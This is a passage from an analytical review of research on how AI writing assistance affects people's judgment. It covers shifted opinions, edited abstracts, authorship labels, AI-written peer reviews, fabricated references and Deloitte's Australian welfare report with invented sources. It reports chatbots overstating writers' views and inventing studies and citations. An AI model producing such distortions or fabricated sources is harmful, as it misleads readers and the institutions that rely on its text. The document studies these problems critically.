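The writers may not have noticed, so the next study gave 669 new writers the same task and warned most of them. Depending on their group, they read in a pop-up that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make their writing clearer and more relevant, or both. They had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. None of the warnings significantly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraph or how often they preferred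 it. A general warning doesn't show a writer which sentence overstates her view, so a tool that highlighted the sentence might work better.

In another study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to change the AI's output instead. First they added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining the problem and asking it not to distort the writer's position. AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without this addition and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

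Reranking worked better. The model wrote several candidate paragraphs from the writer's bullet points, and a second model, trained on readers' ratings from the main study, predicted where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (for it). Call that prediction *s*. A third model predicted from the bullet points where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written unaided. Call that *t*. The difference in extremity is

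δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The system chose the candidate whose predicted position was closest to the writer's, after multiplying the difference by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 if it was more moderate. Extreme candidates got the larger weight because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate. Suppose the writer's position, *t*, is 70, and three candidates have predicted positions of 55, 74 and 85. The differences, δ, are −15, 4 and 15, and the weighted penalties are 6.7, 2.8 and 10.3, so the system chooses the second candidate.

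Choosing less extreme AI paragraphs reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, and the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear, so this choice also reduced AI's boost to both perceived confidence and perceived clarity by about 27%. Röttger and colleagues count this as a drawback, because writers like to seem confident. The smaller boost to confidence is arguably a benefit for readers. But writers choose the tools, so a company that offered the more faithful version could lose users to one that didn't.

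### Why another experiment found more neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues, who also ran the study of AI edits to student essays, found an apparently opposite effect. They asked 100 adults in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use a chatbot running GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among those who wrote alone.

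That increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the essays as for, against or neutral.

The comparison is also not randomized, because the experiment randomly assigned access to the chatbot but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 people with access, the researchers classed the 28 who had the chatbot write less than 40% of their text as light users and the other 27 as heavy users. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and they would probably have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would also dilute any effect of heavy use.

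Heavy users of the chatbot found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without it found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. Light users' essays resembled those written without the chatbot. Light use may therefore be harmless, or people who prefer to do their own writing may produce distinctive essays whatever tools they have.

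The results probably differ mainly because the models had different information about the writers' views. Röttger's writers recorded their positions first, and the model received a rating, reasons or a paragraph that took a side. It then had to argue for that side, and did so more forcefully than the writer. A heavy user in the essay experiment could give the chatbot little more than the question, and a chatbot that hasn't been given the user's view is likely to present both sides. The question matters too, because "it depends" is a more natural answer to a question about money and happiness than to one about whether to make a vaccine compulsory.

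The studies also measured different things. A model could make people's positions both more neutral and more confident in tone, since an essay can confidently conclude that the answer depends on circumstances. Researchers could test this explanation by having everyone record an opinion, then giving the model the question and the opinion for a randomly chosen half of the participants and only the question for the rest.

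### Editing an abstract without knowing who wrote it

If fluent prose discourages checking, people should also change less of it when they edit. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested this with the original abstracts of 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and, for each paper, an abstract that GPT-4o wrote from extracts of it. They had 297 people with some background in computer science, about 80% of them students, edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. Some editors got human abstracts and others got AI ones, and half of each group knew which kind they had.

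Each editor could see the extracts and earned a $15 bonus if one of their abstracts, picked at random, won over at least two of three reviewers. The 159 reviewers compared the edited abstract with the published one without knowing whether AI had written the version the editor started from.

| Abstract given to the editor | Average number of characters changed | Share accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
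| Human, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors didn't know the source, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts, according to the main statistical model. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the peculiarities of AI text, while less experienced ones mistake its fluency for quality. This explanation fits the theory, but probably few participants had doctorates, so it needs a larger test.

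Editors may have checked the AI abstracts just as carefully while changing less, since a good abstract needs few changes. Reviewers accepted the AI abstracts about as often as the human ones, so the lighter editing did no visible harm. However, the reviewers seem to have been generous. An abstract had to score above 50 to be accepted, where 50 meant as good as the published one, yet most edited abstracts passed, including many by students working on somebody else's paper. Nobody had planted errors in the abstracts, so the experiment can't show whether editors would have missed more mistakes in the AI versions.

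Telling editors that AI had written an abstract did not make them more suspicious of it. They changed slightly less of it than editors who weren't told, though the difference could be chance. The effect was clearer for human-written abstracts, which editors changed less when told a person had written them, perhaps out of deference to the author.

### What happens when readers know

Röttger's readers did not know that AI was involved, and readers generally seem to be poor at guessing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about news texts, and when they rated whether a person or a machine had written each text, their ratings were almost the same for both kinds. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports from related studies that more suspicious readers were no more accurate, and that sustained exposure made people worse at recognising fakes.

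Readability can mislead readers about who wrote a text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a person had written the easier text. Participants who received feedback made this mistake less often.

Labels would save readers from having to guess whether AI wrote a text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from apology letters to encyclopedia entries and rate each author. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had in fact written all of the texts, and the researchers chose the percentages at random, so differences in ratings between the percentages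 can't be due to the quality of the writing.

The higher the stated percentage of AI writing, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Trust fell furthest for letters and other personal messages. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. Some readers thought better of the author when told that a text contained no AI writing, much as people value handmade goods.

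Readers had some good reasons for changing their minds. One said that AI was useful for specialist information, but that it was unclear whether the author had verified it. This is a sensible doubt about who is responsible for a claim, and a label can't resolve it. Authors would have to disclose "50% AI" whether they had checked every sentence or none, so the label lowers trust in all of them without showing readers who checked.

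The readers in Japan were rating authors, but labels can affect claims in the same way. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people think they were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A label that lowers belief in true and false claims by the same amount doesn't help readers distinguish between them, though a little less trust might help those who believe too much.

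### Simpler text can help people understand

Readers can't judge a claim they don't understand, and AI assistance has its clearest benefit in helping them understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested a simplifier built on Google's Gemini with 4,563 people and 31 difficult passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They randomly assigned people to the original passage, the simplified one or both, and asked multiple-choice questions about the content. Nobody answered questions on a subject they had studied.

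People who read the simplified text got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers, and 38 points on one question. The overall benefit remained when readers couldn't look back at the text. Guidroz and colleagues all work for Google and were testing its model, but they wrote the questions before seeing any simplified passages, so they couldn't have tailored the questions to the model's strengths.

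The simplifier was also developed with more care than goes into an ordinary request for a summary. Its developers refined its instructions over 824 automated rounds, with scoring that penalised lost information, lost nuance and distorted claims. The chatbots that turned cautious medical findings into general ones had no such preparation. An ordinary chatbot summary may therefore not work as well as the simplifier did.

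Readers of the simplified text were also more confident in their answers, by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This rise was statistically significant in most subject areas, while the gain in correct answers was not. In some subjects, people may have felt they understood more without understanding much more. The effect is small, but research on processing fluency would predict it.

Comprehension questions also leave out much of what a reader needs to judge a claim. Someone can fully understand that "Drug X lowers blood pressure" without knowing that the evidence is one 12-week trial. In *ReLay* (2026), which compares summaries by experts with summaries that a chatbot tailors to each reader, medical annotators chose questions about why researchers did a study and what they found. They left out details of method, which they considered less important for lay readers. That is reasonable for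 a test of basic understanding, but readers need those details to tell a strong finding from a weak one.

### Impressions are not the same as judgment

Most of these experiments measure how readers perceive a text or its author. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) has readers compare original scientific passages with versions that a model improved, and judge which is clearer, more authentic, more trustworthy and more exciting. These judgments don't show whether people can still tell a sound claim from an unsound one.

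For that, researchers need to know which claims are sound, and then measure the difference

D = average belief in sound claims − average belief in unsound claims

for AI-assisted text and for text that people wrote alone. An invented example shows why average trust is not enough:

| | Belief in sound claims | Belief in unsound claims | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided text | 70 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
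| AI-assisted text, first possibility | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| AI-assisted text, second possibility | 72 | 68 | 70 | 4 |

In both cases AI raises average trust by 10 points. In the first, readers believe everything a bit more but still distinguish sound claims from unsound ones just as well, while in the second they have almost lost that ability. The results of the trust game and the persuasion study are compatible with either case.

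Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, come closer to measuring D. They showed 81 people fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. Without any extra information, people gave the fabricated summaries an average score of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that readers could tell which were true. With 81 people, a modest ability could have gone unnoticed, although the fabricated summaries scored higher on average.

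An indicator of how much evidence supported each summary made a big difference. With it, true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. But the researchers had set the indicator by hand so that it was always right. When they tested the real software on 200 answers from a model, it barely beat guessing. Given one false answer and one true one, it would rate the false one as less well supported about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers evidently use a reliable indicator when they have one, but this software can't yet provide it.

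This experiment shows only that people can believe fluent false text when they have nothing else to judge it by. It can't show that AI made them worse at judging claims, because it had no human-written summaries for comparison. They might have done just as badly with fabrications by a skilled human writer.

Asking readers for their reasons can reveal what misled them. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 129 people rated the reasoning in one AI text and one human text on the same topic. Most of them could tell which was which, and on average they preferred the human one. But 33 people rated the AI text higher, and one reason given in this group was that it cited relevant studies. The model had invented those studies, as a quick search would have shown. One pair of texts can't show how common this mistake is, and a person could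 invent references too.

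## Observation of scientific publishing and peer review

Journals and conferences make real judgments about papers, and many make their decisions public. Researchers can search those records for signs that judgment is getting worse. But authors and referees choose whether to use AI, so a difference between AI-assisted papers and the rest may come from differences between the people who use it and those who don't.

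### Complex prose and acceptance

The largest study of this kind, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It uses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before a journal has reviewed them. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

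To find the AI-assisted ones, the researchers used a word-frequency method like that of Liang and colleagues, with GPT-3.5's rewrites of abstracts from before 2023 as the comparison text. They counted a later paper as AI-assisted if the wording of its abstract was close enough to the rewrites. They measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose standard formula is

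206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and reversed its sign so that harder text scores higher. An extra tenth of a syllable per word makes a text about as much more complex as eight extra words per sentence. For quality, they checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to get published. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, but among them, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. This reversal appeared in all three repositories, and also when the researchers counted syllables per word, "-ing" clauses or promotional language instead.

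Papers in the study had at most 18 months to get published. Many social science journals take longer, so some of the papers counted as unpublished were probably still under review. Kusumegi and colleagues allowed for each paper's field and month of posting, which reduces this problem. They also repeated the test on the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' reports even for papers it rejects. The referees' scores, from about 28,000 reports, showed the same reversal.

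### Whether the prose fooled the referees

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But their evidence that the contributions were weak is that referees scored them low or that no journal had published them. This means that referees, on average, recognized the weakness despite the language. The study therefore gives good evidence that complex language no longer indicates quality as it used to, but no evidence that experts have become worse at judging papers, and if anything it is mildly reassuring about their judgment.

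The referees may also have marked down sound papers because they disliked heavily AI-written prose, which some experienced readers recognise. Or complexity may indicate how much of the text a model wrote. A grammar check makes prose slightly harder to read, but a whole draft from a model is much harder, and someone who asks for one may also have put less effort into the research. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the writing, such as whether the results hold up when others repeat the work.

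A cue that reverses is still informative, provided that the reader knows which kind of paper she has. These invented figures give the chance that a paper is sound:

| | Plain prose | Complex prose |
|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 30% | 45% |
| AI-assisted | 35% | 20% |

Suppose the four kinds of paper (plain or complex, written with or without AI) are equally common. For an editor who can't tell which authors used AI, 32.5% of both the plain and the complex papers are sound, so the complexity of the prose doesn't help her judge them. If she could tell, it would help her both with papers written using AI and with those written without it. Spence's signalling model predicts that complexity will become a weaker cue to soundness, but not that the relationship will reverse. The reversal probably reflects who used AI most heavily in 2023 and 2024.

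Later data provide indirect evidence on this. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the first study, checked references in papers up to August 2025. Papers whose abstracts had stronger signs of AI writing cited more works that don't exist. This measure of carelessness doesn't depend on a referee's opinion of the prose, and it supports the view that heavy AI use goes with weaker work. However, the study did not repeat the complexity test. The reversal found in the 2024 data may no longer hold, because AI assistance has since spread to most new papers in some fields and the models have changed.

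### More papers to review

Kusumegi and colleagues found that after scientists started using AI, the number of papers they posted rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using it. People who write in a second language seem to have gained most. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

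These figures may exaggerate the effect of AI. The researchers dated each author's adoption from the first paper that their detector flagged, and an author in a productive spell gives the detector more papers to flag. The researchers say they cannot establish cause.

The number of papers needing review was rising fast before ChatGPT, so tired reviewers had reason to want help well before a chatbot could offer it. In the data from *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ICLR submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 4,915 in 2023. The reviews for the 2023 round came out a few weeks before ChatGPT did. By 2025, submissions had more than doubled again, to 10,497, with 42,571 reviews.

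### Reviews that a model wrote

Pangram classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated and estimated that another 39% involved partial AI use. As with the newspaper audit, false alarms are probably far too rare to explain the nearly 16,000 reviews classed as AI-generated.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared 9,000 of these AI reviews with 9,000 written by people. They write in their abstract that the AI scores were "a full point higher", but the averages in their results section are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3. They call this 10%, though it is closer to 7%. The 0.3 difference is the better figure to use because the paper gives the averages behind it. If one of a paper's four referees has a model write the review, an extra 0.3 on that score raises the paper's average by less than 0.08.

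This may mean that models are more generous, but that depends on whether both groups reviewed the same papers, and the study describes its sample in two ways. The methods section describes 9,000 papers that each had one fully human and one fully AI review. A figure caption instead describes reviews chosen because they were of papers about language models.

Some arithmetic favours the first description. With four reviews per paper, 75,000 reviews cover about 18,750 papers. Suppose that 21% of reviews are fully AI, 39% partly AI and 40% fully human, and that they fall on papers at random. The share of papers with at least one fully AI and at least one fully human review is then

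1 − 0.79⁴ − 0.60⁴ + 0.39⁴ ≈ 50%,

or about 9,450 papers. That is close to the reported 9,000, so the comparison probably does pair reviews of the same papers. In that case AI reviews didn't score higher because they went to better papers. But referees who let a model do the work may be more lenient people, or know less about the subject, and might have scored higher without AI as well.

The reviews also differed in content. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o list the strengths and weaknesses named in each review. Human reviews were 32% more likely than AI reviews to mention clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI reviews were 136% more likely to raise reproducibility and 84% more likely to raise scalability. These relative figures make some of the gaps sound wider than they are. About 17% of human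 reviews named clarity as a strength, so the AI share was roughly 12 or 13%.

More attention to reproducibility arguably improves a review, if the comments are specific to the paper. But a review that pays less attention to relevance is worse, because judging whether a result matters requires knowing what people in the field are trying to find out, and that knowledge is a large part of why editors ask referees.

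Neither the average score nor the list of topics shows whether AI reviews distinguish good papers from poor ones. Two referees could both give an average of 4.4, one by scoring every paper 4 or 5 and the other by scoring weak papers 2 and strong ones 8, but only the second would help an editor choose between papers. Researchers could test AI reviews with the ICLR data by checking whether their scores predict the other referees' scores for the same papers as well as human reviews' scores do.

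### What reviewers write about

In a study that appeared in April 2026, Wu and colleagues labelled review sentences by topic, such as originality, soundness or clarity. They had 188,198 reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, and identified 9,775 ICLR reviews and 5,884 NeurIPS reviews as probably AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reviews contained less about originality and clarity at ICLR, but the difference was slight at NeurIPS.

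Wu and colleagues' comparison is weaker than that of Abdulhai and colleagues, because the reviews without AI all came from earlier rounds, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Those reviews concern different papers and date from before ChatGPT, when both conferences were much smaller. Referees might have paid less attention to originality in 2025 than in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having more papers to review. Wu and colleagues are also inconsistent about replicability. In one passage they report that it gets more attention in AI-assisted ICLR reviews, and in others that AI assistance goes with less attention to it.

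Wu and colleagues found almost no link between the topics that AI-assisted reviews mention and the scores in those reviews, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They infer that referees use AI to write up their opinions rather than to form them. That doesn't follow, because the correlations come only from AI-assisted reviews and so can't show how those reviewers would have scored the same papers without AI. They also cite a study of ICLR 2024 by Latona and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted reviews tended to give higher scores.

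A less prominent result in the same study fits the idea of flattening better. Referees at both conferences rate their confidence in their review from 1 to 5. Confident referees have generally written longer reviews with fewer stock phrases, so an editor could tell something from the text about how well a referee knew the subject. After 2023, ICLR reviews from the least confident referees got longer while the others got shorter, and the differences in phrasing narrowed. Very few referees choose the lowest rating (92 reviews at ICLR 2021), so the change in length could be partly due to chance. Editors can also still use the confidence rating, as long as referees report it honestly.

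### Counting references that do not exist

Low scores and missing topics are open to interpretation, but a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical references in *The Lancet*. As reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), fabricated citations rose twelvefold in two years. The share of papers with at least one of them rose less:

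| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | about 6 times |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | about 10 times |

The two measures can differ because one counts citations and the other counts papers, and a paper can contain several fabrications. Overall, the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or one in 24,000 of the references it checked, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Review articles, which scientists and doctors read for an overview of the evidence, had the highest rate.

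Zhao and colleagues found far more. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, first against two large databases of scholarly work and then, for titles with no match, on Google Scholar. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a garbled title or an obscure publisher. The researchers therefore took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess above it, much as word-frequency studies count excess uses of "delve". For August 2025 they estimated:

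| Source of papers | Share of references fabricated | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 is an estimate that assumes the trend continued after August, when the data stop. The method measures how many more references fail to match than before, so it can't identify which individual references are fabricated.

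Both studies cover PubMed Central, yet Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabrications there in one month as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The audit's design explains at least part of the difference. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the biomedical index PubMed gives to each paper it lists, and left out the other 23%. An invented paper has no such number, so it could enter the audit only if someone had attached another paper's number or a meaningless one. Most fabrications were therefore probably among the references that the audit left out.

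The *Lancet* figures are better evidence of a rise in fabrication than of how common it is. About 9% of the audit's flags were wrong, and the audit did not measure how many fabrications it missed. Practical Neurology lists this limitation, along with the researchers' statement that they could not determine the cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, could be behind some of the cases.

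Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that AI is responsible. The excess first appears in 2023, grows fastest from mid-2024, and is larger in the branches of science that use AI more for writing (a correlation of 0.44). It is also spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references fail to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half fail rose by only 0.1. This pattern looks much more like authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without looking each one up than like paper mills producing wholly fake papers.

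Experts on language models also publish papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

### Who catches them

Existing checks catch some of these papers. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in the rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators weren't checking references, so they must have noticed other problems. Still, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references were in papers they accepted.

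Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into the journals that later published them, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references had survived journal review. The most influential tenth of journals had clearly fewer fabrications and the least influential tenth clearly more, with no steady trend in between. Corrections after publication are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

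This is better evidence that checking failed than anything in the data on complex prose, because identifying the failure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the failure may not be new. Referees have seldom looked up every reference, and before language models they rarely needed to, since an author who cited a paper had normally at least seen its title somewhere. Referees may be checking as much as they always did but receiving papers with more errors to catch.

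A reference in a biomedical journal is still a good sign that the cited work exists, since only about one in 370 (0.27%) is fabricated. An author who cites a fabricated source without looking it up may not have checked other things either. Software can find such references in seconds, so journals could use them as a warning. A real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for is much harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues believe this problem is more common than fabrication, but they have no count of it. They also expect fabrication to be more common in government reports and court filings, which don't have indexes like those in science to check references against.

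The indexes are getting less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that correspond to no real publication. Someone who searches for one of these titles will find it. The method Zhao and colleagues used accepts a title as real if several papers have cited it, so they are less likely to count a reference as fabricated if it has spread widely.

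### Which real papers AI users cite

AI also changes which real papers scientists read and cite, and the early evidence is encouraging. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare readers who came from Google with those who came from Microsoft's Bing, which added a GPT-4 chatbot in February 2023. After that date, readers from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than expected from the comparison with Google. They also opened newer papers and less-cited ones.

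This evidence is stronger than most in the study, because readers didn't decide when Microsoft would add the chatbot. It could still mislead if the chatbot attracted a new kind of user to Bing. Authors who adopted AI for writing changed in the same direction. They cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. Readers who see more varied work can compare more rival claims, which should help their judgment.

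Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in papers with fabricated references. When the fabricated references named real scientists, these tended to be prominent ones, with 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. The valid references in those papers also tended to cite productive and highly cited authors.

The two results could both be true. One describes AI users in general up to mid-2024, and the other describes people careless enough to cite something that doesn't exist, mostly in 2025. One also measures how often scientists have cited the work, and the other how eminent its authors are, which can differ because eminent scientists can have obscure papers. Careful users may search with a chatbot and find work they would have missed, while careless ones take whichever names the model produces most readily. Breaking down the 2025 data by how heavily each author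 relied on AI would show whether this explanation is right.

### Machine-checked proofs

AI models could come to write mathematics papers faster than referees can read them, but a computer can do part of the checking if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments.

Suppose a company released 500 AI-written manuscripts at once, and each needed two referees for 40 hours apiece, a modest estimate for a difficult proof. Reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one mathematician's full-time work. Most of that work would require specialists in the right branch of mathematics, who also have their own colleagues' papers to review.

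Lean greatly reduces this work. An author, or a model, writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's language. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, as each is written in Lean. Who wrote the proof and how elegant the accompanying article is don't affect the result. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel, but it is small and many people have examined it.

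She still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the same as the one in the article. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved for centuries, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement becomes trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number (100 is 1 + 99, for example). The kernel would correctly accept a proof of that statement, and the article might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

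Real mistakes are subtler. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that involves subtraction may not mean what its author intended. An author can also add an assumption as an extra axiom, or leave a gap with a placeholder. Lean can report both, but someone has to check its output for them.

Checking the definitions and the statement usually takes far less work than checking the proof, though for something like the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, the definitions alone are long and technical. Referees still have to judge whether the result is new, whether it matters, and whether the proof contains an idea that people could use elsewhere, which are the questions editors most want them to answer. A proof can pass the kernel without anyone understanding why the theorem is true.

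Manuscripts without Lean proofs may read just as well as those with them, but a mathematician has only the text to go on until somebody works through it. A clear label on each manuscript, with a link to the Lean file where there is one, would again let readers tell the two kinds apart, which they can't do from the prose. Few other sciences can use this solution, because a proof kernel can't check whether a trial recruited the right patients.

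### A test with authors as judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in which the judges knew the subject unusually well. They gave research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. The papers' authors then assessed the agents' research and rejected it in both cases. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, gave similar results.

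The authors would have spent months on the question, so they would know which approaches fail and which results would be surprising. If they rejected work that the referees accepted, that would suggest a polished write-up can get weak research past peer review. But people who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept anyone else's answer. The authors and the referees should therefore also judge other people's research on the same questions, without knowing which work came from the agents.

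## Case reports: official and commercial reports with invented sources

If a government report claims that a policy cuts costs by 30% but cites a real study that found 13%, anyone who opens the study can see the mistake. When the citation is fabricated, the claim still looks checkable, but a reader who searches for the source finds nothing and still doesn't know whether the claim is wrong, the title is garbled or the library is missing a volume.

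Most readers never look up a reference, so an invented one reassures them as much as a real one. It often names a real scholar, which also misleads readers about who supports the claim. Readers can use a report's sources to find an ordinary error, but a fabricated citation only looks like a source they could check.

Fabricated citations are fairly easy to prove once someone checks, because the named author can confirm whether she wrote the book. Researchers have counted fabricated citations in journals, but nobody has done so for government and consultancy reports, so the evidence there comes mostly from individual cases.

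### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, a "Big Four" accounting and consulting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

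Officials looked at the footnotes before then. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law include a list, dated 1 July, of "formatting issues" in the draft. Nine of the twelve entries concern web links that were broken or contained a stray space. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking links could not catch them.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the press about the errors, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked the department about several sources. In six footnotes, Deloitte had cited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford for a book about Centrelink, the welfare agency, with different page numbers each time. Page numbers normally suggest that the writer consulted the book, but Crawford had confirmed that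 it didn't exist. A second book under her name and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams didn't exist either.

Five days later the journalist sent more questions. Deloitte had quoted a federal judge, whose name it misspelled, on the government's duty to have evidence that a welfare debt is owed. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs and don't contain the quotation. In three places, it also cited the case by the number of an unrelated migration case.

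Officials also went through the footnotes one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many had minor faults, such as a missing co-author or an outdated link, but officials couldn't find about ten works that the journalist had not asked about. Some of those may exist somewhere they didn't look. Their spreadsheet records whether each work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

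In its first draft of a press statement, Deloitte said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening it sent the department a list of corrections. In all six footnotes, it replaced the invented book with the same real chapter, by Crawford and two other scholars, and gave no page numbers. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with a real one by her about the structure of the information commissioner's office, and added a source by other authors. Because the invented book had no correct title to restore, Deloitte was choosing new sources for sentences it had already written.

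One of the disputed sources, an article by Terry Carney, was real, though Deloitte had given it the wrong title. Deloitte had cited it in support of building the welfare system from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that modules would leave more room for human assessment of complex cases. They could debate whether the article supported Deloitte's proposal only because the article existed.

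### What Deloitte told its client, and what it repaid

On 2 September, Deloitte wrote to Australia's Department of Finance that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. Staff had used it to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained in a letter of 8 September that Deloitte had never told it about this use. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, not for preparing citations. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

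The same letter demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. The news site iAfrica puts the refund at $290,000, but that seems to be the whole contract's value in US dollars.

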